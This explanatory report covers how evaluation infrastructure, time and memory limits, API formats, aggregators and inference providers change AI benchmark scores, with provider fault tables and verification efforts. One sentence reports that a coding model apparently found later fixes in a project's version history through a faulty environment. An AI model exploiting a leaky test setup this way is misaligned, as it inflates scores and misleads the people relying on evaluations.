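Evaluators can't always get every task to run. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with its infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of the remaining 477 tasks has solved 334. Its score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 66.8% (334/500), if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, to 71.4% (357/500), if it would have solved them all. The omission can therefore make such a model look at most 3.2 points better or 1.4 points worse than it is.

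The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks, typically because their tests need network access or because the project's code conflicts with other software it depends on. It calculated that without them, GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's own leaderboard would fall only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run on that leaderboard, so the excluded tasks are not simply the hardest ones.

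A faulty environment can also expose the solutions. For example, the coding model IQuest-Coder apparently found later fixes in a project's version history.

Time limits can affect scores far more than missing tasks do. Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, gives each task a fixed amount of real time, from about ten minutes to several hours. Time spent waiting for the model's API counts toward the limit, so a busy service or slow hardware leaves the model fewer steps. In Brand's example, GPT-5.2 scored lower at a higher reasoning effort than at a lower one because it ran out of time. With five times the limit, the score rose by 15 points, which is as large as the Kimi K2 Thinking gap.

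In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* compared results on the same benchmark at six levels of memory and processing power, with the model, scaffold and tasks unchanged. At the strictest level, the system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded its allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no cap, that rate fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher.

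Up to about three times the specified allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The score barely changed, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Models could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large statistics packages instead of writing the calculation themselves. A generous allowance therefore changes which solutions can succeed, and so changes what the benchmark measures.

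Anthropic found a much smaller effect on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Epoch's view that the environment usually matters little is about right for SWE-bench but too optimistic for Terminal-Bench. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

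The scaffold and the environment can also interfere with each other. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Pi and OpenCode gave the agents a different version of the program Node from the one the grader used. In 13 of 5,778 attempts, an agent rebuilt part of a project with the wrong version, the grader crashed, and the attempt counted as a failure. These failures were rare, but anyone comparing scaffolds would wrongly attribute them to the model or the scaffold's design.

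The developers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to choose new resource limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in 2026, allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time. Evaluators can also tell from its version numbers which old results they can keep. They need to rerun the models if the tasks, tools or resources change, but only regrade the old answers if the grader changes. Changes to the documentation require neither.

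## APIs, providers and errors

An agent running in a scaffold sends the model a new request at each step. A fault in the API, the aggregator or the provider can lower the test score even if the evaluator set up the test correctly.

### What the API leaves out

Most services accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so evaluators can use one program for many models. The program sends the conversation so far with each request, but the standard format leaves out the private reasoning that a model generates before it answers or calls a tool. An agent that worked out a plan at one step therefore receives only its past actions at the next, and has to work out the plan again.

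OpenAI's newer Responses API can carry the reasoning over. Epoch AI says OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from this API. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a "3% improvement in SWE-bench with same prompt and setup", based on internal tests. It doesn't include "up to", name the Verified version, or specify whether 3% means percentage points or a relative gain. For a model that scores 70%, a relative gain of 3% would be about 2 points. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 does 5% better on tau-bench through Responses, and attributes this gain entirely to the preserved reasoning.

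Epoch AI's larger example is a 23-point difference on tau-bench, which it describes as the gap between the Chinese developer MiniMax's own API and standard Chat Completions. But MiniMax (2025) compared M2 with and without the model's earlier reasoning. M2 scored 87 with that reasoning and 64 without it on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The differences on the other four benchmarks were smaller. M2 scored 69.4 with the reasoning and 67.2 without it on SWE-bench Verified, and the gaps on the other three ranged from 6 to 12.6 points.

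Switching APIs isn't always necessary or sufficient for passing a model's earlier reasoning back to it. MiniMax's version of the Chat Completions format has an extra field for the reasoning, and an evaluator who uses Anthropic's format can still forget to send it back.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds newer evidence for the same conclusion. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised old messages. The score, which compares the model's efficiency with a human's, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI calls these changes API settings, but they could equally count as part of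 the scaffold, so the distinction between benchmark setup and model access isn't sharp.

None of this affects GPQA Diamond, because the model answers each question in a single reply and has no earlier reasoning to lose. Epoch AI's methods page for its Benchmarking Hub still lists Chat Completions as the API for OpenAI models. The same page describes the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "new", so this information may be out of date. If Epoch AI still uses Chat Completions for SWE-bench Verified, the Hub may understate OpenAI models' scores on that benchmark by a few points.

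### From the aggregator to the running model

An aggregator translates the evaluator's request into the form each provider expects, and a setting can get lost in the process. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the model performed the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Brand later explained that a request for high effort produced medium effort. In OpenAI's own figures, high effort scores 7 points above medium on GPQA Diamond. An evaluator who tested only one effort level would have little reason to suspect a problem, because the answers would still look complete and normal. According to Epoch's post, Bedrock did not receive the right setting from OpenRouter, whereas Brand blamed the provider.

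The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% when accessed directly through the API of another provider, Fireworks. But Epoch AI lists Fireworks, when accessed through OpenRouter, among the services that refused requests and returned empty or incomplete answers. Some apparent differences between providers may therefore come from the aggregator, or from the limits a provider sets for the aggregator's traffic.

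The provider runs the model with an inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang. A chat template first turns the conversation into one long text, with the markers the model learned in training. After the model replies, a parser finds any tool calls in the text and converts them into a form the scaffold can use. An error in the template or the parser can make a capable model look unable to use tools. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging Kimi K2's tool calls and recommends versions of the model with corrected chat templates. According to Brand, only about 20% of Kimi K2's tool calls worked in vLLM at first. Evaluators who ran the model themselves instead of using a provider could have had the same problem.

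People often suspect providers of quantizing models, or storing their parameters with fewer bits, to save money. In *Auto Exacto*, an OpenRouter announcement, Oliva (2026) reports that quantization alone had no measurable effect on tool calls, and more often blames the parsers. Oliva also cites Brand's GPQA Diamond data, in which providers with very different levels of quantization had nearly identical median scores. OpenRouter sells access to these providers, so it has some reason to defend them.

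### The provider experiment

Epoch AI ran five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider. The models were GLM-4.6, gpt-oss-120b at all three effort levels, an instruct version of Qwen3 235B, and two versions of Kimi K2 (Thinking and 0905 Instruct). To save money, Epoch averaged 4 runs instead of the usual 8 to 32. On tau-bench Retail, it used the same provider for both of GLM-4.6's roles. When a request failed, the software retried it up to three times. If there was still no answer, Epoch counted the question as wrong.

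Scores varied between providers for every model, though by different amounts. According to The Decoder's description of the GLM-4.6 chart, which covers 15 providers, Together and Fireworks' own API scored about 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%. A 40-point gap is far too large to be noise, even on a test with only 198 questions.

Epoch AI found several kinds of fault. The last column of the table adds what an evaluator could do about each one.

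| Fault | Where it appeared | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Provider refuses requests because too many arrive (a rate limit) | Fireworks via OpenRouter, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow; especially with GLM-4.6 | Send requests more slowly and retry for longer |
| Empty or incomplete answers, although the model has not reached its token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks via OpenRouter | Detect them and retry |
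| Lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras | Change provider |
| Output limit too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras, with gpt-oss-120b | Leave the provider out, as Epoch did |
| No answer within ten minutes | A few responses | Allow more time |
| Model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit | Rare | Check whether it also happens elsewhere |
| Wrong reasoning effort | Amazon Bedrock via OpenRouter, with gpt-oss-120b | Compare scores and answer lengths at different levels |

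The output limits matter because reasoning models write so much. To run GPQA Diamond properly, gpt-oss-120b needs room for more than 32,000 tokens.

Epoch AI also concluded from tests of GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 that providers serve new models noticeably worse than established ones. This is plausible, but the models differ in more than age. The Qwen3 version was an "instruct" model that doesn't reason at length before answering, so output limits and timeouts were less likely to affect it.

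OpenRouter sponsored the experiment and had a commercial interest in the subject. Two months earlier it had launched Exacto, a service that sends requests to the more reliable providers, and evidence that providers differ helps sell it. But the results don't make OpenRouter look good, since the worst problems with refused requests occurred on its routes.

### What lost answers do to a score

A model's score is roughly its accuracy when it can answer multiplied by the share of questions for which the evaluator receives usable answers. A model with 80% accuracy whose provider loses half the answers scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Lost answers could therefore explain nearly all of the GLM-4.6 gap, even if the model was equally accurate at the best and worst providers.

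Occasional failures alone wouldn't lose that many answers, because the software tried each question up to four times. If attempts failed independently 20% of the time, all four would fail for only about one question in 600. Losing half the questions this way would require 84% of attempts to fail. But failures caused by rate limits aren't independent. If a provider is refusing requests, it may refuse all four attempts when they are made in quick succession.

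Software also retries a request only if it recognises the failure. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied providers of open-weight models in late 2025. They list wrong status codes and empty error messages among the ways an API can fail while nominally supporting a format. An evaluator's program could mistake such a reply for a finished answer and mark it wrong. The researchers also found that speed, context length (how much text the model can take in) and error behaviour varied more between providers than prices did, so price is a poor guide to quality.

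The formula probably overstates how much incomplete answers lower the score. Models tend to give their longest answers to the hardest questions, which they might have got wrong anyway. If a provider cuts off a tenth of the answers, and the model would have got only half of those right, the score falls by 5 points instead of 8.

Careful evaluators don't normally publish scores with so many failures. Epoch AI says it makes sure no errors remain in its Hub results, "except in pathological cases". It says it counted errors as wrong answers here because it was testing the providers. The 40-point spread is therefore wider than a reader of the Hub would see, and closer to what a hobbyist would get by running a script once and accepting the result.

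The Hub's rule is slightly looser than that footnote suggests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that since 19 November 2025, the Hub has allowed a run to finish with up to 2% of its samples failed. This could lower a score by 2 points at most, and by only 0.4 points for a model that solves 20% of the problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and the services that run them, is more persistent. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it makes up to 30 attempts, reviews the remaining failures by hand, and withholds results affected by persistent API failures.

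Clearing errors fixes only the faults an evaluator can see, so the gpt-oss model running at the wrong effort level would still pass all of these checks.

### Checks on providers

In May 2026 Brand said that all the bugs described in the talk "are fixed nowadays". That may be true, but similar bugs have appeared since.

The best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index in August. It runs the official version of each model on its own machines, then compares providers with that reference on tool calls, hard science questions and recall from long documents. For GLM-5.2, the providers with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, a year after its release, some providers scored 22% on tool calls, against 37% for the reference. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same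 effort setting, which resembles the Bedrock fault. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most providers matched the reference within the margin of error.

OpenRouter gives a more hopeful account, in which providers differ widely at launch and then converge. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, supports this with two sets of benchmark results for gpt-oss-120b. The providers' scores were far apart in August 2025, six days after the model came out, and much closer in September. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces a chart from that August in which eight services scored 93.3% and Amazon's scored 80.0%. But Clark also found that tool calls varied between providers significantly more than standard benchmarks suggested, so a provider with normal scores on GPQA Diamond can still be a poor choice for testing an agent.

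In August 2025 OpenRouter began checking whether each tool call is valid, names an existing tool, and has the right kinds of arguments. Exacto used these results to choose providers for five models, including GLM-4.6. In March 2026 OpenRouter replaced the hand-picked lists with automatic ranking, which applies by default to requests that include tools. Oliva reports that the share of requests with faulty tool calls fell from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, though the measurements covered only about the first two days.

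OpenRouter regularly runs GPQA Diamond and tau2-bench on each provider, according to its *Auto Exacto* documentation. It moves a provider down the list if the provider's score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline, which is the median score from roughly the first 21 days of testing. If testing starts at a model's release, providers may make the most mistakes during those weeks, and a fault shared by most providers could set the baseline too low.

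Evaluators can't rely on this ranking alone. By default, it doesn't apply to a plain question-and-answer test, and it can reorder providers every few minutes, so one run may use several. OpenRouter fixes the provider when it runs its own benchmarks, and other evaluators can do the same. OpenRouter's GPQA Diamond scores aren't directly comparable with openbench's, because openbench shuffles the options so that the correct answer is always B.

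Developers have started checking providers too. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that Kimi K2's performance was inconsistent across providers and that users had no easy way to check. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool sends a provider a fixed set of prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API.

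Moonshot AI released a broader version of its provider tests with its K2.6 model in 2026. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks, including image tests and a mathematics test with long answers, meant to reveal faults that short benchmarks miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd scores users had reported, so its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons. After fixing such mistakes, it still found widespread differences between its API and other providers' APIs.

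A company that sells access to its own model has an interest in that finding. The tool-call check also treats Moonshot's API as correct, so it can't reveal faults there. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by running the model itself, which is expensive for a large model.

### Comparing open and closed models

Faulty serving can make open-weight models look further behind closed models than they are. Evaluators usually access closed models through the developer's own API or a partner working with the developer, but they often access open-weight models through outside providers. These faults rarely raise a score, so averaging over many models doesn't cancel them out.

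Private benchmarks are the most exposed to provider errors. Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own API as a reference, but notes that it often has weaker data security than outside providers. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret may therefore avoid the service most likely to run the model correctly. If open models trail closed models by more on private tests than on public ones, poor serving could be part of the reason. The developers may also have trained their models on material from the public tests.

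Epoch AI faced this choice with FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly secret. It ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks "for data security", after finding that the model did as well there on public benchmarks as on DeepSeek's own API. That rules out a large general fault, but it is weaker evidence about faults that appear only in very long answers, which FrontierMath may need more often than the public benchmarks do. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so these earlier scores can't be compared with scores on the corrected version.

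SemiAnalysis, a research firm that compared open and closed models in 2026, ran the open models itself. It used the sampling settings the developers recommended, and the hardware and vLLM versions in use when each model came out. This removes the providers from the comparison, but early versions of vLLM may have had bugs, as they did for Kimi K2.

The effect of serving on the comparison depends on the model and on how careful the evaluator is. Most providers would give a fair result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but an evaluator who ran GLM-5.2 through a provider with a tight output limit could halve its score on hard questions.

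### How the effects combine

Epoch AI calls both the scaffold and the provider the biggest influence on results, and The Decoder notes that Epoch's diagram marks both as "high impact". By May 2026, Brand ranked the scaffold first. The evidence doesn't show which matters more, because the scaffold figures come from published scores on SWE-bench Verified, while the provider figures come from GPQA Diamond and tau-bench. The size of the provider effect also depends on how errors are handled, and much of the 40-point gap might disappear with 30 attempts per question instead of four. A fair test would run one model on one agentic benchmark with every combination of several scaffolds and providers, and report scores before and after clearing errors.

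Such a test would also show whether small effects add up, as Epoch AI claims. Some should partly cancel, since a new prompt or temperature can raise a score as easily as lower it. Lost answers can only lower the score, and losses at successive stages compound. If three stages each lose 3% of the answers, a model with 80% accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.97³, or about 73%. One such loss alone would lower the score by 2.4 points.

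API errors are more likely to disrupt agent tasks, because each task takes many requests. If 1% of requests fail permanently and a task takes 50 requests, only about 61% of tasks will finish without a failure. When a request fails, the scaffold may end the run, or it may report the error to the model and let it try again. A provider's faults could therefore lower a score by many points with one scaffold and hardly at all with another.

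Oliva's figures suggest that agents recover from many errors. When OpenRouter changed its ranking, the share of requests with faulty tool calls fell by 36% for gpt-oss-120b, but the model's score on an airline version of tau-bench rose by only 2 points. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share fell by only 16%, but the score rose by 5 points.
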